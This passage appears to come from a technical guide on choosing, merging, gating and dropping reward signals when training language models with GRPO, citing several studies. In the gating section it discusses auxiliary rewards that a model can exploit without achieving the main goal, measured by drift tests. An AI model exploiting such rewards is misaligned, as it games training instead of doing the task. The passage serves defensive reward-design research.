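A second reading is useful if it improves agreement with a judge the developer trusts. To test this, the developer can have that judge score a sample of answers, centre all scores within prompts, and compare the judge's scores with the old reward and with the average of the old and new ones. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a similar measure, the correlation of advantages, and found that reward models that agreed more with an expert model were generally better to train on. Scoring the same answers several times also shows how much of a judge's error is random. The developer should repeat the comparison during training because the gap between judges can change, as it did in Yang and colleagues' 8B medical run, where it grew from 29 to 44 points.

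A step reward is worth keeping while it often varies in groups where every answer fails the final goal, because GRPO computes advantages from reward differences within a group. Keeping the reward after the model has mastered the step adds little computation if the reward is easy to compute, and it will penalise failures if they return.

If the other rewards explain nearly all of a reward's variation and it measures the same thing as one of them, the developer should merge the two. Averaging them and giving the average a single weight reduces noise without counting the quality twice. Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging near-duplicates before whitening, and the results for Block Dropout are modest further evidence for treating them as a unit. The developer should still read the criteria before merging, because the similarity threshold of 0.60 that Yang and colleagues tried often grouped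 criteria that shared a topic but required different things.

A competing reward should stay if the developer would accept the trade-offs its weight implies. The developer can check this directly by comparing pairs of answers that have the same weighted sum. If one answer in a pair seems clearly worse to the developer, the weights are wrong or the developer's preference isn't linear in the rewards.

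Gating is appropriate when a model can earn the extra reward without achieving the main goal. To find such rewards, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measured how far it drifted from the original. On mathematics, the copies trained on extra rewards drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness. This test identifies rewards that are easy to exploit. Some of them, such as brevity, are legitimate, so a large drift is a reason to gate a reward but not necessarily to drop it. A small drift doesn't prove that a reward is sound. The evidence for gating is stronger than for this test, because gating prevented collapse in both the mathematics and coding experiments, and Liu and colleagues' conditional length reward also improved accuracy on AIME. But gating needs a main reward that the developer can trust, which a rubric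 may not provide.

The developer should drop a reward if the answers it scores highest are no better than others even when they meet the main goal, as with the reward for negative answers. In less obvious cases, the most direct test is to train with and without the reward and have a trusted judge compare the results. Each version needs more than one run, because two of Yang and colleagues' runs with the same settings ended 3.1 points apart.
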